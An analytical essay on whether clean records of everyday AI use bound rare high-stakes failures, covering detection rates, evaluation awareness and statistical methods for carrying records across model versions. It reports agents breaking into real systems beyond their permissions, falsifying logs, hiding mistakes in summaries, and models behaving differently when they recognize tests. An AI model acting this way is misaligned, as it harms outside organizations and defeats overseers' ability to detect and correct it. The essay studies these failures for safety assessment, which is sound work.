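One reply is that developers will get many tries. AI systems have become more capable in fairly small steps, and developers will have aligned a long series of them before any could overpower humanity. Each system is evidence about the next, and Carlsmith accepts that people can learn from failures that don't end the world. One such failure was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* builds on the same idea by recommending that developers make it a top priority to detect and correct a misaligned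 model after training, so that they don't have to get everything right the first time. Developers can also raise the stakes in steps, so that no step is very far from what they have already seen.

Another reply is that dispositions generalize. The same weights answer both recipe questions and dangerous ones, and training on millions of varied examples may be more likely to produce general honesty than honesty only about recipes. If so, the everyday record is evidence about high-stakes use even where the two share no situations. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment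 research makes no further progress.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disagrees. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that alignment may still be as hard as the Apollo program, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out.

The treacherous turn is a weaker objection to relying on everyday use if the model hides its goals imperfectly. A hostile model would have to hide its goals in every conversation, even though each copy samples its words partly at random. If it gave itself away once in a billion responses, and someone noticed each slip, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through a day of ChatGPT's traffic undetected. The volume of everyday use therefore provides evidence about such a model, and more of it than any laboratory could collect.

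Most conversations, such as one about boiling an egg, give a hostile model no reason to answer differently from a friendly one, so the answers can't distinguish them. The trials that count are those in which a hostile model would have been tempted to misbehave. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers ask separately whether a model has the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm. A chatbot without tools has almost no opportunity, which mostly explains its clean record. They expect arguments from lack of means to weaken fastest as models improve, and arguments about motive, for which everyday use is the weakest evidence, to matter most in the end.

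### Whether behavior changes with the stakes

Researchers can't put a model in a position to take over the world, but they can raise the stakes in a prompt and see whether its behavior changes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with even odds of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average value. The average ranged from $10 to $10 million. At each size, the study tried 41 sure sums, 50 times each, to find where the model switched between the gamble and the sure sum. The gap between that sum and the gamble's average value, as a percentage of the average, measures the model's caution. A model with a gap of 15% would give up a gamble worth $10 million on average for a sure $8.5 million.

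| Model | Gap at $10 | Gap at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 8B | under 4% | under 4% |

In a separate test at small stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave almost identical answers however the question was worded. A developer who ran thousands of small trials on them would have got a very precise estimate that was wrong for large sums. All four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew, which is reassuring. But the money was imaginary and every gamble had even odds, whereas safety researchers worry about bets with a small chance of an extreme outcome.

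Higher stakes don't always improve a model's behavior. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each dilemma had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, and both fell on the same side of any threshold in the professional rules, so the correct action was the same. Three AI judges scored the answers, which averaged 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. The scores for the two versions differed by more than 20 points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value. Models did better at high stakes in 38 of those combinations and worse in five.

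The pattern is clearest in medicine. Llama 3.1 70B told patients what they were entitled to know in every high-stakes case, but scored only 8.8% when the omitted information seemed minor. On confidentiality, ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes but 30% at high stakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that both results arise because models disclose more when a situation seems serious. A developer who had seen only Gemma's low-stakes record would have expected it to keep patients' secrets in serious cases too. The judges often disagreed with one another and no professional checked the scenarios, but the overall gap between high and low stakes stayed between 9 and 11 points whichever judge the researchers used.

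*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in cooperation games by a constant changed how often models cooperated by as much as 64 percentage points, even though nothing real was at stake. The five models often shifted in opposite directions. In experiments with people, larger real payoffs usually change behavior only modestly, so the models aren't simply imitating a human response to higher stakes.

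These experiments count against a simple form of the reply that dispositions generalize, because a model's behavior at one level of stakes can be a bad guide to its behavior at another. They don't support the treacherous turn either, because a model that grows more careful with $10 million, or too ready to reveal a patient's secret, isn't hiding anything. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that behavior held steady under rewording when the prompt stated the consequence of falling below some limit, such as a bridge closing. Models then treated the limit as a fixed rule. When the prompt left them to decide how much a bad outcome mattered, small changes in wording shifted their choices. The study had only three purpose-built cases of each type, but if the pattern holds, everyday trials will be more informative about high-stakes jobs with explicit limits than about those that leave the model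 to judge.

### Tests that a model recognizes

High-stakes situations are so rare in everyday traffic that developers create them artificially. A laboratory can run 2,995 high-stakes trials in an afternoon, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand if the model never fails. If one everyday query in ten million is high-stakes, it would take about 30 billion queries to produce as many trials. But the model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, 2,995 trials without a failure are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real high-stakes situations than they seem.

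Models can tell tests from real use to some extent. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the distinction inside all six models it examined. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could usually separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. This shows that the information is present in the model but doesn't show that the model acts on it.

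Telling a model that a situation is real does not reliably convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were talking to real users still judged that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher made them more likely to suspect a test. A model might also mistake a real emergency for an exercise.

Counting how often models mention being tested underestimates how often they recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Towards Understanding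 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, also found that models hardly ever mentioned being tested, but cautions that some were probably aware of it.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect test awareness that a model doesn't state. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then applied three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The symbol was also an imperfect sign of test awareness. With no special instructions, the model added it to 91% of questions from a well-known exam benchmark but to none of the harmful requests in a standard safety test, although the original model's output had expressed suspicion about 14% of those requests.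 The model seems to have learned to recognize exam questions, which is a different skill from recognizing harmful requests.

The experiments that matter most for safety change whether a model believes it is being tested and measure the effect on its behavior. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed reasoning about being tested in models' thinking during tests for covert actions, which a model conceals from its users or developers. Inserting the reasoning could reduce covert actions and removing it could increase them, so some of the good behavior depended on the belief. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal activity instead and found effects that differed between models in size and even in direction. On this evidence,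 how much a developer should discount test results depends on the model, and the discount could be close to zero.

None of these experiments varied stakes and realism together, but the first-critical-try argument is about situations that are both high-stakes and real. Everyday traffic is real but mostly low-stakes, and laboratory tests can only simulate high stakes. A developer could predict behavior in a real emergency by measuring how behavior changes with stakes in the laboratory and adding that change to the behavior seen in everyday traffic. The prediction is sound if the effects of stakes and realism add together. They don't in a treacherous turn, because the model misbehaves only when the situation is both real and important enough to be worth it.

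Mikaelson and colleagues ran a small version of this check. In another set of gambles, played for tokens, they changed who would benefit, then attached a consequence to the winnings, and then did both at once. For every model with usable results, the combined effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects. This is the right kind of experiment, but it couldn't have revealed a turn because no model stood to gain anything by hiding what it would do.

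## Failures that the record does not show

An experimenter who offers gambles to a model records every choice it makes, while a developer with a billion users learns of a failure only if somebody notices it. The zero-failure bound is meant to be an upper limit on how often a model fails, but the record behind it contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

### Correcting the bound for missed failures

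The detection probability, d, is the chance that someone notices a failure, given that it happened. Each query then adds a known failure to the record with probability p × d, and the chance that n independent queries add none is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The rule of three now limits pd instead of p, so the 95% bound on the failure probability becomes

p = 3/(n × d)

| Detection probability | Bound after a billion queries with no known failure | Failures expected in those queries at that rate |
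|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 10% | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3 in a million | 3,000 |

If the developer detects only 1% of failures, the bound is a hundred times weaker. The billion queries could have contained about 300 failures, of which the developer would have expected to notice three but happened to notice none. The developer could get the same evidence by picking ten million answers at random and checking them thoroughly.

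The formula gives each failure a separate chance of being noticed. That suits users, who may or may not complain, but not an automated monitor, which will miss every failure of a kind its makers never thought of. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor misses a certain kind of failure, a clean record is at least 10% likely however often the model fails in that way, so no number of queries can produce a 95% bound. Perfectly correlated tests have the same effect in Salako and Zhao's calculations.

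### Six break-ins in 141,006 runs

Until July 2026 Anthropic knew of no test in which Claude had broken into a real organization's computers. Then OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations.

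Applying the rule of three to the apparently clean record would have put the rate below 2.1 in 100,000 runs. Counting the six runs gives 4.3 in 100,000, about twice that bound. But four of the six attacked the same company in the same test, and if we count three incidents instead of six runs, the rate equals the bound.

The models were playing a hacking game that required finding a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. An internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that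 the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found all three by the next day, so evidence of the April incident had been in its files for about three months. Anthropic says monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

These tests used models without their usual filters, so the rate is weak evidence about Claude's public service. But they show that the probability of detecting a failure can be close to zero simply because nobody has looked. Anthropic could correct its record because it had kept the transcripts.

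### Why failures go unnoticed

Developers often don't have the transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic let some business customers opt out of having their prompts and answers stored. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer sees none of their conversations. Privacy also limits which stored conversations a company may examine. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehavior, but only where users' settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models.

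The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then try to work out whether ChatGPT helped cause it. This is a sensible way to choose a few conversations out of billions, but it is more likely to find failures that upset people. A user whom the model flatters into a bad investment may stay cheerful until long after the conversation ends. People harmed by someone else's use of a model may not report the harm, because they may not know a model was involved.

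Monitors can also miss problems and flag legitimate activity, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents, warns about its own monitoring. The few published error rates come from laboratories, not live services. In 2025 OpenAI researchers tested monitors on a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, and one that saw only its actions caught 60%. Detecting 60% of failures raises the bound only slightly, from 3 to 5 in a billion. Unread traffic raises it far more. If a developer stores half of its traffic, examines 5% of what it stores, and recognizes 40% of the failures it examines, d is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 1%.

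Someone also has to act on an alarm. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier.

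When a model conceals its failures, it lowers d for the failures that matter most. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack also falsified parts of their own logs.

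OpenAI has published one measurement of how often its models try to hide things. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In some of these summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol told its continuation to hide mistakes or other misbehavior. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. The drop suggests that Astra writes such instructions about eight times less often, but the detected rate would also fall if Astra had only become better at wording them so that the monitor missed them. To tell these apart, OpenAI would need to know its monitor's miss rate on each model.

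For people outside the company, d has another factor, the chance that the company discloses the failure. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and according to Fortune (2026) OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone. If a developer discloses half of the failures it knows about, the bound outsiders can calculate is twice as high as the developer's.

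### How long discovery took in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal model, without the full safeguards of its public products, a research question about government spending on skin medicines. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. On June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia, it then got around blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It ran commands on the server, copied internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

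Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach by an OpenAI agent before OpenAI reported it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs and had documented it by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

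According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By September 28, when the company apologized, its list of what the model had retrieved included credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It can therefore take even longer to establish how severe a failure was than to establish that it happened.

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
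|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent attempted to get revenue data with other people's access keys | May 15 | May 25 | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | From July 9 | At least a week later | A week or more |
| OpenAI model wrote stray instructions into its own summaries | July 18 | August 9 | 22 days |
| OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 55 days |
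| Claude's earliest break-in | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days |

Delays like these shorten a model's usable record. If it takes 55 days to find a failure, a model that has been in service for 90 days has a usable record of only 35. If its developer replaces it after seven weeks, it leaves service before any of its record is usable. Insurers have the same difficulty with accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim, and they set money aside for them.

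The true delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it can include only failures that someone has found. New cases from the summer kept appearing in the autumn. At the start of October OpenAI told officials in New South Wales that one of its models had gathered non-public statistics from a state fire-history service, probably in June, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The police site had marked the tip as spam.

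Both companies began their reviews after the Hugging Face attack, so many old failures surfaced together. For those failures, d was very low before the reviews and much higher afterwards. OpenAI was working through 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and had notified over 100 organizations, according to The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. Some of those notices cover cases in which OpenAI couldn't tell whether the information was meant to be public, so the total isn't a count of confirmed break-ins.

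### Reporting duties and missing denominators

An American airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure. Airlines also report their departures and flying hours to the government every month, so an analyst can divide the number of accidents by either figure to get an accident rate like the one for the older 737s.

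NASA runs a confidential reporting system for near misses that receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA cautions that these reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. To measure frequency, many airlines analyze flight recorder data from routine flights, which lets them calculate the share of landings that were too fast, whether or not the pilots reported it.

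AI has some counts of failures but almost no figures for the exposure that produced them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and researchers, relies largely on news reports, so its count rises when journalists take more interest in AI. It couldn't have included the Medicare breach before September 2026. That month, OpenAI began a voluntary reporting program with six reports on misbehaving models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the reports shouldn't be taken as evidence of how often models misbehave. The Medicare breach wasn't among the six, though OpenAI had known about it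 for a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* suggests that it was on the slow track, which handles cases that affect outsiders.

Two laws in force in late 2026 require developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably leaves out a break-in at a statistics portal. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under both laws, the duty begins when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Neither law requires the developer to say how many queries or agent runs the incidents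 came from.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. That would raise d, but calculating a failure rate would still require companies to publish how many runs they searched, as Anthropic did when it reported 141,006.

### Harms that are too large to miss

People who argue from volume can reply that a catastrophe would be noticed. If a model had helped someone kill ten thousand people, the deaths would be news within days. For such events d is close to 1, and the original bound of 3/n still holds. The 2026 cases lend this some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack on Hugging Face the most severe incident the company has identified so far. That attack came to light within weeks, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized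 its own agents were responsible. The less serious Medicare breach went undetected until OpenAI searched for past failures.

The reply works for the claim that no model has yet caused a sudden disaster that people could recognize as the work of an AI. It is weaker when people can see the harm but not its source. In September the research group Transluce reported failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The pattern matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to them. After an epidemic, investigators might never learn that the person who made the pathogen had asked a chatbot for help with one step. In such cases d is the chance that people notice the harm multiplied by the chance that they then trace it to the model.

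The reply also fails when harm is spread thinly. A thousand deaths in one building would be among the worst disasters in American history. But heart disease kills about 680,000 Americans a year, and if poor advice from chatbots added 1,000 deaths, the 0.15% increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

A record without disasters is also weak evidence that none came close. Suppose a company's agents had made 100 unnoticed break-ins, each with an independent 1% chance of shutting down a hospital. There would be a 37% chance that no hospital shut down, so a record without a disaster would be unsurprising. The company could find the break-ins by searching its logs, before any hospital shut down.

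## Whether a record carries over to a new model or to wider use

A company that searches its logs and finds no break-ins has evidence about the model that produced those logs. By the time the search ends, its customers may be using a different model, or far more customers may be using the same one.

### How quickly the counted system changes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, six weeks after its staff began using an early version, and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's tests and outside studies that year covered at least five other Claude models: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Models also seem to spend less time inside the company before release than they used to. Delaney and colleagues put that time at about six months for GPT-4. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI may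 have used it internally for longer.

A developer can change the system prompt, the filters and the tools between releases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a business building on another company's model often can't hold that model fixed, because the supplier may update it without notice. If a government office has used such a model for a year to evaluate tenders, its clean record may cover several models, and the office may not know when one replaced another.

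### Starting the count again

The strictest response to a change is to start the record again from zero, as Chambers recommends. His example is the Cloudflare outage of July 2, 2019, when one bad rule in a web firewall took down a large part of the internet. The proven-in-use clause of IEC 61508 is also strict, and Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) call it "too Draconian" in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They accept that a small change can wreck a system's reliability but say this is rare. They think the old record is still relevant after a small change, though less so, and that the hard part is working out how much less.

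After a model change, a busy chat service can rebuild its record faster than an aircraft maker can. A version that handled 3 billion messages a day for seven weeks would collect 147 billion of them. If the messages were independent and someone would have noticed any failure, a clean record would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 2 in 100 billion. But if one message in ten million is high-stakes, the same seven weeks supply only 14,700 high-stakes trials, and the bound for those is about 2 in 10,000. Each restart discards these scarce high-stakes trials along with the rest.

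### Carrying the whole record over

The opposite response is to add up the clean use of every version, as Waymo does with its mileage. Applying that total to the newest version assumes that all versions have the same failure probability.

Some analysts, for example in the nuclear industry, take a milder approach and treat the old and new systems as draws from one population of similar systems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, object that the assessor must then assign a probability to every distribution the population might have, and can seldom show that two pieces of software are similar enough.

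They also found that one method is conservative before any testing but becomes optimistic after clean tests. In this method, an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one starts with the same beliefs about both systems' failure probabilities. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, these starting beliefs give an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's certainty is 26 in a million.

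Tests without failures quickly rule out a very bad system. If engineers improved a very bad old system into a mediocre new one, the new one will pass many more of the tests, so the assessor has to keep considering that possibility.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues' own method lets part of the record carry over. They had in mind cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system, where the job and the surroundings stay the same. The assessor states two beliefs. One is about the old system, for example 99% confidence that its failure probability is no higher than one in 1,000. The other is c, the confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the worst expected failure probability that fits both beliefs. Before any tests of the new system, this is

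1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

where p is the limit claimed for the old system and α is the doubt about that claim. With p = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the result is 0.111, so the assessor has to allow that the new system will fail one demand in nine. The formula is this harsh because the remaining 11% of belief may all rest on a system that fails every time. A few clean tests are enough to dismiss such a system.

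The table shows the new system's worst-case expected failures per million demands after tests with no failures. Every row assumes 99% confidence that the old system fails at most 1,000 times per million demands.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Belief that the old system had no faults | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None stated | 5,130 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
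| 99% | None stated | 1,710 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 4,700 | 360 | 37 |
| 90% | 95% | 4,200 | 61 | 6 |
| 99% | 95% | 750 | 23 | 2 |

In the top two rows the estimate can never fall below 1,000, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has claimed only that the new system is as good as the old one and that the old one fails at most 1,000 times in a million, so in the worst case the new system fails 1,000 times in a million. The estimate can go lower only if the assessor has reason to think that the old system failed much less often than that or had no faults.

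We can apply the same formula to a chat service. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that its retiring model had a catastrophic failure probability of at most one in a trillion per message, and 90% sure that the successor is no worse. After a billion clean messages from the successor, the worst-case expected number of catastrophes in the next billion is about 0.04. An observer who started with no opinion and saw only the successor's messages would expect one, so the old record has cut the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

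But the developer needs good grounds for both beliefs. To be 99% confident from the record alone that the catastrophe rate is at most one in a trillion messages, it would need 4.6 trillion messages without a catastrophe. That would take about four years at 3 billion messages a day, and no model named above has been in service anywhere near that long. The estimate also stops falling at about one in a trillion, which at that traffic is roughly one catastrophe a year.

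Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c, though people in several industries rely on the idea informally. For example, American rules for medical devices let a manufacturer show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

### Which changes count as improvements

How high c can be depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues give the example of engineers who add an independent safety monitor to a system and change nothing else. The new system can then fail only on inputs where the old one also failed, so c should be close to 1. Adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers from an unchanged model is close to this case, so most of the old record should carry over. Some doubt remains because the added part may have faults of its own, as did the safeguard rule that caused the Cloudflare outage.

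For a fix to a known fault, they say, confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have made things worse. But a new tool, such as the ability to send email, means a chatbot can fail in ways it couldn't before, and none of its old conversations tested for those failures.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that a replacement component may meet its written specification more reliably than the old one and still cause more system failures, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

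### The same system in new conditions

The same mathematics applies when one system moves to a new environment, with c as the confidence that the new environment is no harder than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues give the Ariane 5 rocket as a cautionary example. Its builders reused the inertial platform, a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, and believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

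Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues worked through a milder example in August 2026. A driverless car has operated in a city through the winter, and the assessor wants to know how safe the unchanged car will be there in the summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, where a scenario is a short sequence of traffic events. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The aim is to show that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000.

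With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in that claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 0.899, after which more winter scenarios add little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 summer ones, so about eight old winter trials provide as much evidence as one new summer trial.

Even these figures look generous. Salako and colleagues' formula covers the same beliefs, and it gives 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. One set of beliefs that meets every stated condition is enough to produce the lower figures:

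- 70% that the car fails in one scenario in 10,000 in both seasons
- 10% that it is perfect in winter and just over the limit in summer
- 10% that it is just over the limit in both seasons
- 10% that it always fails in winter but fails in only one summer scenario in 10,000

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. Under Salako and colleagues' formula, confidence peaks at about 0.86 with 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls rather than leveling off. With 10,000 scenarios it is 0.755, below the assessor's 0.8 before seeing any driving.

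Salako and colleagues illustrate this effect with a driverless car that moves to a new city. Its developer is 90% confident that in each city the car causes at most one hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, and 95% confident that the new city is no worse than the old one. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as an average human driver there. The figures below follow from their formula.

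| Clean miles in the old city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 76 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 76 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

At first the old record helps a great deal, but beyond about 460 million miles it makes the developer's task harder. A car that exactly met its goal would cause ten deaths on average in 100 billion miles, so a car that caused none is most likely almost perfect in the old city. The developer's 5% doubt then becomes decisive, because the car could still be poor in the new city, and more miles in the old one can't rule that out.

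The decline comes from the worst-case method, and a developer could avoid it by justifying further beliefs, for instance that a car can't be close to perfect in one city and worse than human drivers in a similar one. Without that justification, a trillion clean messages from an old model may be no stronger evidence about its successor than a much shorter record.

### What a retrained model would assume

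Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates and retraining, to future work. Extending their analysis to such changes is harder than it looks, because retraining can alter the failure probability in every kind of situation at once. A change of season alters only how often each kind of situation comes up, which an analyst can measure from weather and traffic records.

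A developer who applied the method to a retrained model would therefore need another reason to believe that the new model is no worse. It can test for common mistakes by giving both models the same questions and comparing the results. Both models will show zero catastrophes in such a test, so the only evidence left is the developer's history of updates. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for successive products, an observer who starts from ignorance and sees eight updates in a row make nothing worse can be 90% confident that the ninth won't either. But someone would have to establish that none of the eight made anything worse, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a developer can release a worse version without realizing it.

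If an old model's record is clean because the model knew little about pathogens, that record may not carry over to a successor that knows more biology. The developer has reason to think the new model is more likely to cause a catastrophe involving pathogens. In Littlewood and colleagues' formula, the old record contributes nothing once c is no higher than the doubt about the old system.

The old model's record is most useful just after a release, when the new model has little record of its own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work on driverless cars in which operation before a change strengthens a safety claim when data from after the change are scarce. For a chat service, data on common failures may be scarce for only hours, but data on high-stakes failures could stay scarce for as long as the model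 is in use.

### Starting small and expanding

A developer can also keep the model the same and let more people use it. Many industries start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe this practice mathematically, using a method they first published in 2021. They calculate the chance that the system will get through a stated amount of future use without a mishap, rather than estimating a failure rate.

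Let P be the confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, its failure probability could be anything. Suppose it then handles T demands cleanly, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have done the same. The probability that it will handle k times as many further demands cleanly is

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

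The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest result. With P = 0.82 and k = 1, the smallest result is 95%, at an x of about 0.48. The worst case is therefore a faulty system with about an even chance of surviving the record, because a much less reliable one would probably have failed already and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next stretch too.

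T doesn't appear in the result. A thousand clean demands support the next thousand exactly as well as a billion support the next billion. What matters is how large the next step is compared with everything so far, and how confident the assessor was at the start. Bishop and colleagues calculated the starting confidence that different steps require:

| Next stage, as a multiple of all past use | Starting confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
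|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the next stage is a fifth as large as the record, an assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system has no faults can become 95% confident that the next stage will be free of mishaps. If the next stage is a hundred times as large as the record, the assessor has to start out about 95% confident to reach 95%, so the record adds almost nothing. With a starting confidence of zero, the method guarantees nothing, however many clean demands the system handles. The theorem needs this starting confidence because a clean record is consistent with both a system that has no faults and one whose fault is too rare to have appeared yet. A single mishap proves that the system has a fault, which removes all the confidence that depended on it having none.

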